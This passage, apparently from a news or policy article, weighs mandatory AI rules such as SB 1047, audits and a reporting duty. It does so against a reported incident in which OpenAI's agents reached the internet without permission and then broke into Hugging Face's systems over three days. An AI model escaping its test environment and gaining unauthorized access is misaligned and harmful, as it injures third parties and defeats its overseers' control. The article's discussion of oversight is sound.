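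Supporters of mandatory rules argue that companies shouldn't decide how closely anyone examines them. METR's investigators could study the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI allowed it, and Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Mandatory rules also address the competitive problem behind the weakened promises to pause, because they bind a company's rivals too.

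Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and Calvin says it could have led to mandatory audits and extra measures against loss of control. But the bill might not have prevented the attack. An annual audit could easily have missed an attack that lasted three days. OpenAI could have stopped the test even without a law requiring it to maintain a shutdown mechanism, but its staff saw several warnings and let the work continue.

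A broader duty to report would have addressed that failure more directly. If the law had required OpenAI to tell the state when agents first reached the internet without permission in late May, officials would have had more than a month to ask questions before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Lawmakers could write such a rule without deciding which tests or capability thresholds are right, so the argument that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules is a weak objection to it.
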